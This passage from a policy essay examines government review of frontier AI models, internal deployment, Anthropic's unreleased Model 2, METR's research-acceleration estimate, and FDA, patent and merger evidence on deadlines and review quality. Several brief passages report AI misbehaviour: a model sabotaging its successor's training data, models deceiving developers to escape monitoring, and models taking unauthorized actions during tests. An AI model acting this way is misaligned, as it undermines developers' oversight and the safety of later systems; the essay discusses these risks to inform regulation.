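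Patel worries most about companies using unreleased models for AI research in private. A model that helps to build its successor could pass on a hidden fault, for example by tampering with the training data, and the successor would be better able to exploit it. Patel therefore argues that a model too untrustworthy for the public is also too untrustworthy for this work, and that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build the next one.

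This is probably right about models that deceive their makers but less convincing about misuse. Thousands of strangers may try to trick a public model into explaining how to make a weapon, while a company can vet its own researchers and record what they do. So a model could be dangerous to release and still be fairly safe in the hands of a small team. Even so, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

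### Anthropic's unreleased Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, gives the clearest public example of a model that stayed inside a company. It describes Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) called the model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic's staff used both models "heavily" for coding, for tasks that a model does by itself and for generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic was less sure of its risk assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability. It raised its estimate of the risk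 of serious misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

No public evidence shows that Anthropic would have released Model 2 if it had expected a quicker or more predictable review, which is what it would take to count the model as a strategic response to slow reviews. The timing might suggest such a response, since the government had withdrawn Fable 5 and held up GPT-5.6 only weeks earlier. Anthropic told Axios, however, that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggested that the model might instead be specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. None of these reasons depends on how long a review would take.

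The case shows that a company can get a good deal of use from a model without selling it. Staff used Model 2 for some of the same work as Mythos 5, and neither the public nor most governments had any reason to know it existed before the report came out.

### How much faster AI research has become

The value of keeping a model inside the company depends largely on how much the model speeds up research. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of this question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees to the study for eleven weeks. They interviewed some 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

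METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It based the estimate mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

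Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But they lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, and much of their evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research.

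Readers also have to take some of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August estimate. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, but it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

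If progress has doubled in speed, a 30-day hold now lets a developer's internal models move as far ahead of its public ones as a 60-day hold did before. Faster progress may also raise the value of research a company can do with chips it would otherwise use for customers, although METR did not estimate that value. The faster progress doesn't show that holds increased internal use, since Anthropic's researchers would presumably have used the same models after release. They already had Mythos 5 while customers had Fable 5, which has the same weights.

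### Delays to both release and internal use

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a complete pause in AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. In a passage that Johnson quoted, he wrote that Anthropic had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", which is close to the opposite of a move toward internal use. The company had put off some launches because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models, and had limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring.

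The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks, which Johnson described as a delay to the model's release. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had pushed back the training of its next-generation model. A delay to training holds up internal use as well as release, so the company can't make up for it by giving staff the model before release.

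These decisions are evidence that a developer doesn't always use a model more internally while its release is held up. They don't show how a developer would respond to a delay caused by a reviewer, because Anthropic imposed these delays on itself and the two passages may refer to different models. A company that doubts its own safeguards has a reason to restrict its staff's use of the model too, unlike one that considers its model safe and is waiting for a government's answer.

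Amodei also wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Such a wait would make a hold on release more expensive for a developer with scarce capacity. If it blocked all the extra research in the earlier example for 14 days, a 30-day hold would cost $236 million instead of $180 million, and the developer would have more reason to press for a quick review. The effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could run older models on the idle chips.

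### Computing costs, safety findings and competition

Mythos helps test whether government reviews explain long periods of internal use. An early version was available to most of Anthropic's employees by late February 2026, and Fable 5 reached the public about 15 weeks later, on 9 June. Most of that time passed before President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety.

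Computing costs may also have played a part. Outside commentators suggested in April that such a large model would be slow and expensive to serve until Anthropic received more suitable chips. Either computing costs or safety concerns could explain why Anthropic limited the release to a small group of early users. But Anthropic chose partners for defensive cybersecurity work, which fits the safety explanation better. If it had merely been short of chips, it could have charged a very high price and let customers decide whether the model was worth it.

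Safety findings can hold up internal work as well as releases. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Some stayed paused until staff could check them or install better monitoring. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. A company that chose internal use for this reason would be responding to what it expected a review to find, so a guaranteed review date would not change its decision.

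Competition can give a company reason to release a model or to keep it internal. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes the worry that a company that slows down too much will lose customers to a rival with a better product. But a company that wants to stay ahead in research, or fears that rivals will learn from its model, has a reason not to release it. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay announced in November, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but other things may have affected the price, including rumours of a breakthrough against encryption that had spread over the preceding weekend.

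To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know when staff first got access to each model, when the developer submitted it for review and was allowed to release it, and what share of computing capacity went to internal work. The scarce-capacity explanation would look much stronger if that share rose only when reviews ran unexpectedly late and fell again after release. Companies keep most of this information confidential.

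### Which rules apply inside the company

California's SB 53 is unusual in dealing directly with internal use. Using a model internally doesn't trigger the transparency report, but a large developer's published framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

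Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office, generally within 15 days. These include some incidents inside a company, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. None of these rules requires a developer to wait before giving a model to its staff. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues say California will still need to respond to the challenges that would arise if AI fully automated AI research.

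The EU's rules are less clear. The AI Act mainly places duties on developers that put models on the European market, and it largely exempts research and development before then. Its preamble says the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Stix and colleagues found that some existing legal frameworks could in theory cover internal deployment, but also cited experts who saw internal deployment as a possible loophole.

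Developers that sign the EU code accept some duties that begin before a model's release. They agree to assess serious risks throughout the model's life and to protect its weights against theft, including by insiders. They must also describe in a Model Report how they have used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. But the report is due around the time of market release, so a company that never releases a model like Model 2 may never have to write one.

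Company frameworks go further in some respects. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. These cover important internal models as well as products, which is how the public learned of Model 2. The policy also sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the company might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic, which both wrote the threshold and decided when it had been met, said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met it because of what it expected from future models.

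Some proposals would replace this discretion with a fixed wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer register a fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, with exceptions for emergencies. It would be predictable, and it would apply even to a model the developer never meant to release.

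Patel would instead require a developer to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. A company could then no longer advance its research by keeping its best model secret. But a late safety review would delay the company's research as well as its sales, so an unpredictable review would harm it far more than it does now.

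## Choosing when, where and whether to submit a model

A developer that plans to release a model can choose when to submit it, which country's reviewers see it first and, where review is voluntary, whether to submit it at all. Some of these choices are timing games, in which a developer's best date depends on what rivals or reviewers do. There is little public evidence that AI developers have made any of these choices to avoid an uncertain review.

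| Choice | What it requires | Public evidence from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Submit before a rival | A large reward for launching first, and a good chance that the first to submit launches first | Companies compete over launches, but submission dates are mostly secret |
| Wait for a rival to go first | Later reviews that are much shorter than the first | None |
| Submit an unfinished model to hold a place | A queue, and permission to swap the model later | None |
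| Release before a rule takes effect | A known date, and an exemption for models already released | None |
| Choose which country tests first | Reviewers in two countries, and freedom to choose between them | One model withheld from British testers, for unexplained reasons |
| Stay outside the review | A voluntary review or an exempt category | An exemption for open models, but no known case of a developer opening a model to use it |

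### Racing to submit first

In 1985 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published a model of two companies deciding when to adopt a new technology. The technology gets cheaper over time, which is a reason to wait, but the first company to adopt it earns more. If each company can see and respond to the other's moves, and the advantage of being first is large enough, one company will adopt so early, for fear that the other will adopt first, that it ends up no better off than the other.

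Suppose two developers would each be ready to submit a model on day 60. Each day sooner costs $10 million, because staff hurry and leave more faults to repair, and launching first is worth an extra $300 million. If every review takes 30 days, the first to submit is certain to launch first. One developer can therefore gain by submitting on day 59, its rival can respond by submitting on day 58, and so on until day 30, when hurrying costs the whole $300 million.

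If each review is instead equally likely to take 10 or 50 days, the first developer to submit launches first only three times in four. The prize is then worth an average of $225 million to the first to submit and $75 million to the second, a difference of $150 million, so the first submission comes on day 45. If reviews were predictable, it would come 15 days earlier, and the model would be less thoroughly prepared. A reviewer that promised fixed review times would therefore have more reason to reject poorly prepared submissions.

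### Waiting for a rival to go first

When reviewers have to invent tests for a new kind of capability, a developer can sometimes finish review sooner by waiting for a rival's review to end before submitting. Suppose the rival is 45 days into a 90-day review, and a developer that submits now would also wait 90 days. If the developer holds back and later reviews take 30 days, it waits 45 + 30 = 75 days in total. If later reviews take 60 days, it waits 105 days, so submitting now is quicker.

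If the first review takes F days, later ones take L days and the rival's began s days ago, holding back takes F − s + L days. That is less than F only if L is less than s, meaning that later reviews are shorter than the time the rival has already spent under review.

A developer therefore never saves time by waiting for a rival that hasn't started its review. If both models were ready today, and the first review took 90 days and later ones 30, the developer that held back would wait 120 days instead of 90. At $10 million a day, it would lose $300 million in sales. Each developer would wait for the other only if going second had some other large benefit, such as learning which safeguards the reviewers demand.

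Reviewers could also remove the reason to wait by using their new tests on models already under review. In the first example, the review of a model submitted now would then end within 30 days of the rival's, by day 75.

### Medical devices that went first

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School measured how much longer pioneers wait for approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to an earlier abstract with the same title (2014), Stern used medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first device in each new product category with the next one.

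Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than followers, which implies roughly 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Earlier studies of drugs had found that pioneers got through faster.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with technological novelty, although one might expect reviewers to need time to understand a new technology. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. From 1998 some modified versions received a new product code, and these were delayed even though the agency had years of experience with such devices. Stern attributed much of the delay to uncertainty about procedure, with companies unsure which data to present and the FDA unsure how to assess them.

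Published guidelines seem to have shortened approval times considerably. In Stern's study of nine devices for which the FDA had issued formal guidance, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Among the four device types FDAnews lists, the fall ranged from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents. Some of the fall may be due to experience, since the FDA could have written guidelines for devices it had already learned to assess. The figures are also averages, so they don't show whether approval times became more predictable.

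The cost of the delay is less clear because its description changed between versions. The business school's summary gives it as more than 7% of a product's expected lifetime revenues, but the published paper gives it as more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers. In the 2014 version, the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This fits the idea that some companies let others go first, but small companies may not have been able to afford the longer approval. The study doesn't show that any company held back a finished device to wait for a rival.

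The waiting rule suggests that few companies would have gained much time by waiting for a rival's approval. When a follower's approval takes 21 months, a company should wait only if its rival has already spent more than 21 months in the process, and it could save at most about seven months. Waiting for guidelines could be more attractive. If they cut approval times by six months but don't help pending applications, a company should wait whenever it expects them within six months. A government that announces future guidance may therefore cause a lull in submissions unless it promises to apply the guidance to models already under review.

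President Trump's June order put AI developers in this situation by setting a 1 August deadline for the new framework. OpenAI still took GPT-5.6 through government testing in June and early July. One case is weak evidence, but OpenAI probably valued an early launch more than waiting several weeks for rules that might not help.

### Holding a place and beating a new rule

A developer could also submit a model before it was finished. In the earlier example of a single review team whose reviews took either 10 or 50 days, models waited 65 days on average for a review to start. A developer that needed another 30 days of training could join the queue with an early snapshot, replace it later and get its result a month sooner. Other developers would have the same reason to do this, and the queue would soon contain models that weren't ready for testing.

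A developer could submit an early snapshot of a model to save a place in the review queue. Reviewers can prevent this by starting the clock only when they receive the version the developer intends to release. Testing the snapshot would be worse, because further training could make the results out of date. Companies planning a merger sometimes withdraw their notice to regulators and refile it, but that gives reviewers more time rather than saving a place in the queue.

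To release a model before a rule takes effect, a developer needs to know the date and have the model finished. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 about three weeks before the framework was due. Despite the timing, these are poor examples of companies trying to release a model before a review, because government testers had examined both models beforehand and OpenAI had agreed to delay its public launch.

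### Mergers too small to report

The best evidence that companies respond to a gap in review comes from mergers. Before 1976, American companies could complete a merger before antitrust officials knew about it. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) describes these "midnight mergers", which companies completed quickly and quietly because a court would find them hard to undo. The government's challenge to one gas company's purchase of its only potential rival lasted 17 years. In 1976, Congress required companies to report large mergers in advance.

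In 2001 the reporting threshold rose abruptly from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used the change to study what companies do when a review is removed. It compared newly exempt mergers with those that companies still had to report, before and after the change. Within each group, it also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers, because antitrust officials mainly worry about mergers between competitors. The sample contained over 57,000 mergers across 18 years.

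Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributed effectively all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the rise at 324 mergers a year. The companies acquired in these mergers had combined revenues of $50 billion to $61 billion over ten years, depending on the method.

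This isn't evidence that companies disguised large mergers as small ones. The law forbids them to manipulate a deal's value to avoid reporting it. A cluster of deals at the threshold would also be weak evidence of this, because companies favor round numbers when they price deals. Wollmann found 293 deals at exactly $50 million and only a handful at values just above or below.

Stapp accepted that the new threshold had increased merger activity but objected to the word "stealth". The industry categories were much broader than the markets in which companies compete, and the data could not separate harmful mergers from useful ones. Companies might also have chosen smaller targets to avoid mistaken enforcement, expense or uncertainty.

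Later research on dialysis clinics answers part of this objection. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse. Requiring companies to report all dialysis mergers between 1996 and 2017 would have cost $10 million and brought benefits of roughly $2 billion.

These studies show that an exemption can change what companies do, and that the loss of scrutiny can cause harm. They provide much less evidence about timing. Promising a decision on time won't bring back a company that avoids review because it fears the decision itself.

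### The exemption for open models

Axios' unnamed sources say the White House framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Semafor cited an earlier Politico report, also based on unnamed sources, that vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software.

A developer could in theory avoid a review by publishing a model's weights, but it would usually give up a lot of money. In the earlier example of a model that earns $10 million a day until day 120, the closed version earns $900 million after a 30-day review. An open version released on day 0 would have to earn $7.5 million a day to match that, even though other companies could run the same model and charge less. If the review took 75 days, the open version would need only $3.75 million a day. Publishing the weights is more tempting for a company that makes its money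 from something else, such as advertising or chips.

For now, a developer doesn't need the exemption, because it can keep its model closed and decline a voluntary review. But companies may not want to decline. OpenAI cooperated over GPT-5.6, apparently because Sam Altman expected that to be faster than a dispute with the government. According to a person familiar with the matter cited by The Information, Altman called the limited preview the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible.

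The exemption could matter much more if review became mandatory, because it would give developers a reason to publish a model's weights, which they can't later withdraw. California's law and the EU code base their thresholds on the computation used in training, so publishing the weights doesn't take a model below them.

### Whether American or British testers go first

Companies in other industries choose where to seek approval first. A London School of Economics blog article describes how makers of heart stents long faced much lighter requirements in the EU than in the United States. The FDA wanted a large randomised trial, while European approval often required only laboratory tests or a small trial. Doctors in the EU could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the EU almost a year earlier. The makers were responding mainly to how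 much evidence each regulator demanded, rather than to how predictable its timetable was.

In AI, the documented attempt to set the order of reviews came from a government. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the story to two unnamed sources, one of them a senior US official. The stated purpose was to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

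The request followed the logic of the June order, which *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes as giving the US government a preview ahead of anyone else. The administration soon reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented.

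Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* attributes the story to the Financial Times, which called it the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations got access. The White House's request may have influenced this decision, but the public reports don't establish when officials made the request, and Anthropic hasn't explained its decision. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same week, so any American pressure at the time didn't stop every company from submitting a model to the institute.

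There is no public evidence that Anthropic was avoiding a slow or unpredictable British test. AISI was the only non-American government body to get the original Mythos for safety testing in April. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network.

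The order of testing can still affect whether a second country tests a model. Suppose an American and a British review are each equally likely to take 10 or 50 days, independently of each other. A developer that runs both at once waits 40 days on average for the later result. If the British review can't start until the American one ends, the average is 60 days. British law doesn't require the review, so the developer can skip it and wait an average of 30 days. A US-first rule therefore increases the average time saved by skipping the British review from 10 days to 30.

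This could weaken scrutiny even if the American review were excellent, because the two teams may find different faults. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

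### Companies that have seen the rules

Large American developers know more than others about how the US government will review models. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*, citing The Information, reported that officials briefed leading AI companies on the June order while still planning it. A few smaller companies attended the August briefing on the finished framework, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's report that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from these conversations. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the framework.

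The advantage could be worth tens of millions of dollars. In the earlier example, covered models wait exactly 30 days and others don't wait. A developer that knows which group its model is in can book computers for the right day. One that thinks there is a 50% chance of coverage does best to book them from day 0, since idle computers cost less than lost sales. If the model turns out to be covered, the developer pays $4 million a day for 30 days of unused capacity, or $120 million in total. Not knowing therefore costs it $60 million on average.

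The unequal access is well documented, but no public evidence shows that a company has changed a release date because it had seen the framework, or trained a model to stay just below the threshold. Even the companies at the briefing may not know the exact threshold.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the rules secret. A column in Semafor argued that obscurity around offensive cyber capabilities could be strategically valuable. A published threshold would also tell developers how capable a model could be without triggering a review. The order requires the method for measuring cyber capabilities to be classified, although Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense* reported that this requirement applied to the framework itself. Officials could therefore publish whom to contact, what to submit and how long each step should take without revealing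 the threshold.

Public information has sometimes become scarcer. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil noted in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that details of the May testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

Smaller developers would probably gain the most from clearer procedures. Rogers found in *Regulating the Innovators* that when US regulators relaxed the rules for some medical devices, innovation increased most among smaller companies with less regulatory experience. Those companies may have benefited from cheaper compliance as well as having fewer rules to learn, so the finding doesn't show how much clearer procedures alone would help.

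## What deadlines do to the quality of a review

Firm deadlines make a review easier to plan around, but testers may have to stop before they have found what is wrong with the model. How much a firm deadline weakens a review depends largely on why some reviews take longer than others.

### How many faults a review finds

Suppose a serious fault takes testers 20 days to find on average, and they are as likely to find it on one day as on any other until they do. The chance of finding it within T days is

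1 − e^(−T/20)

where e is about 2.718. A 30-day review then finds 78% of serious faults. If reviews are equally likely to last 10 or 50 days, the short ones find 39% and the long ones 92%, an average of 66%. An extra 20 days adds only 14 percentage points, while losing 20 days takes away 38, because testers find most faults early. This kind of unpredictability is bad for the public even if it costs the developer nothing.

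Now suppose the testers begin with a quick screen that flags a third of all models, including 80% of the faulty ones. Flagged models get 50 days of review and the rest get 20. The average is still 30 days, but the reviews now find 86% of serious faults.

In both cases the developer can't tell beforehand how long its review will last. In the first, the length depends on chance, such as who is on leave that month, while in the second it depends on evidence about the model. A reviewer that removes arbitrary variation will usually find more faults in the same average time, but one that removes evidence-driven variation will find fewer. For example, if the reviewer promised to finish every review within 30 days, flagged models would lose 20 days of testing. The average review would fall to about 23 days, and the share of faults found would fall to 75%.

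| How the reviewer sets the length | Average length | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days for every model | 30 days | 78% |
| 10 or 50 days, by chance | 30 days | 66% |
| 50 days for a random third of models, 20 for the rest | 30 days | 73% |
| 50 days for flagged models, 20 for the rest | 30 days | 86% |
| 30 days for flagged models, 20 for the rest | About 23 days | 75% |

Unless the screen flags at least 51% of faulty models, the reviewer would do better to give every model 30 days. A developer that learned what the screen looked for could also train its model to pass, so the screen may stop working by next year.

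The model also assumes that testers can find a fault on their first day. Without this assumption, a predictable review that is too short can be worse than an unpredictable one. If a fault always took exactly 40 days to find, perhaps because testers had to build a new test, 30-day reviews would never find it, while reviews with an even chance of lasting 10 or 50 days would find it half the time.

Both kinds of variation appeared in 2026. OpenAI's extra weeks of work on Astra followed a finding about the model's hacking ability, so they were largely evidence-driven. But a developer's doubts about whom to contact in the US government have nothing to do with how dangerous its model is.

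### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best-known evidence on deadlines comes from American drug approvals. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The agency was to decide on nine in ten applications within six months for priority drugs and within 12 months, later cut to 10, for others. It could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed these targets. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

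In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the data in the same journal. Carpenter's team reanalysed the data and stood by their conclusion. Carpenter then studied the question again with other colleagues, using a longer series of drugs.

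The second study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in either of those months. For other drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month under the 12-month deadline and in the tenth month after Congress shortened it. The peak moved with the deadline, so the deadline almost certainly caused it.

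They then looked for later safety problems among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. These estimates are very imprecise. The reported standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals.

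*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* provides some support for the idea that deadlines make reviews worse. It covers 222 products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if short reviews were always worse.

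The likely explanation is that reviewers finish easy cases quickly. The screening example shows how misleading this can make a comparison of short and long reviews. Suppose 30 of 300 models have a serious fault. The screen flags 100 models, of which 24 are faulty, and the 50-day reviews of those models miss about two of the faults. The other 200 models include six faulty ones, and the 20-day reviews also miss about two. The longer reviews therefore miss about twice as many faults per model reviewed, 2% against 1%, even though they were much more thorough.

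Near-deadline approvals are open to the same doubt, because reviewers may take all the time they have over a drug that worries them. Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with this by controlling for the disease, the drug's priority status, the company's experience and the number of existing treatments. They also compared drugs that were similar on such measures. Neither method can account for reviewers' worries that the data don't record.

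Their explanation is that deadlines rush the last steps of a review. The FDA usually settles a drug's label, including its warnings, near the end, and staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines made them hurry this work. The FDA also consulted its outside advisers on fewer drugs after the deadlines took effect. Drugs approved just before a deadline seemed to get even less outside advice, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

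Regulators' incentives make this account plausible. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, but a bad approval may take years to discover and may never be traced to haste. A reviewer of AI models would face similar incentives. The late steps in an AI review include deciding which safeguards a model needs and who may use it, so rushing them could produce weak safeguards even if the earlier testing was sound.

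### Rushing without a formal deadline

Reviewers also hurry to meet informal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals rise at the end of each month and surge in December. Their data went back to 1980 and covered the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither rose before the other's holiday.

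None of these agencies is known to have had a target for the end of the calendar year, and the FDA's budget year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a break. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than other drugs for the same diseases approved in the same year. The pattern was similar in the United States and the EU, although the American estimate fell just short of statistical significance. The December drugs also had more reports in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in that month.

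This is better evidence of rushing than the formal deadlines, because a drug's difficulty has no obvious connection with the calendar. December drugs were no more novel than others. Companies also didn't seem to be aiming for a lax December review. To do that, they would have submitted ordinary applications in February and priority ones in June, but submissions didn't surge in either month. The extra reports of side effects came from drugs that the FDA actually approved in December, while drugs that were due for a decision then had no more side effects than others.

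The measure of harm is weaker, since a drug can attract more reports merely because more people take it. Allowing for market size didn't change the American results. Cohen and colleagues estimated between 1,400 and 9,000 additional deaths a year, but they counted every excess report of a death as a death caused by the drug. They also pointed out that laxer review could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious, although that would be a reason to relax standards all year.

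Reviewers may therefore rush even when a review has no official time limit. An AI company's developer conference or the last week before a holiday could have the same effect as a time limit, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

### Patent examiners with less time

Some of the clearest evidence of what reviewers do when they have less time comes from the US Patent Office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion in grade cut the time an examiner had for an application by roughly 10% to 15%. Supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a field, so promoted examiners didn't get systematically harder cases. Some other promotions and pay rises left the time unchanged, which helped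 separate the effect of time from the effect of seniority.

An examiner who rose through all the grades in the study ended up with about half as much time for each application. This raised the share of applications granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, after accounting for years of experience. Frakes and Wasserman also found that examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for obviousness. Those rejections take the most work because an examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents. Inventors who got patents from these examiners were less likely to get European and Japanese patents for the same inventions, which suggests that some of the extra American patents were invalid.

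Haste pushed patent examiners toward granting applications. The law presumes that an invention deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't explain what is wrong with an application has to grant it. Examiners spend an average of only 19 hours on each application, including the search and any correspondence with the applicant.

Testing a frontier model is similar in some ways. Testers look for disqualifying faults, and where review is voluntary, the release goes ahead unless they find one and persuade the developer to act. Giving them less time would then mainly cause them to miss faults. If the developer instead had to satisfy reviewers that its model was safe, reviewers who ran out of time might reject or delay a good model. A short deadline would still lead to mistakes, but more of them would hurt the developer.

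### What patients gained from faster reviews

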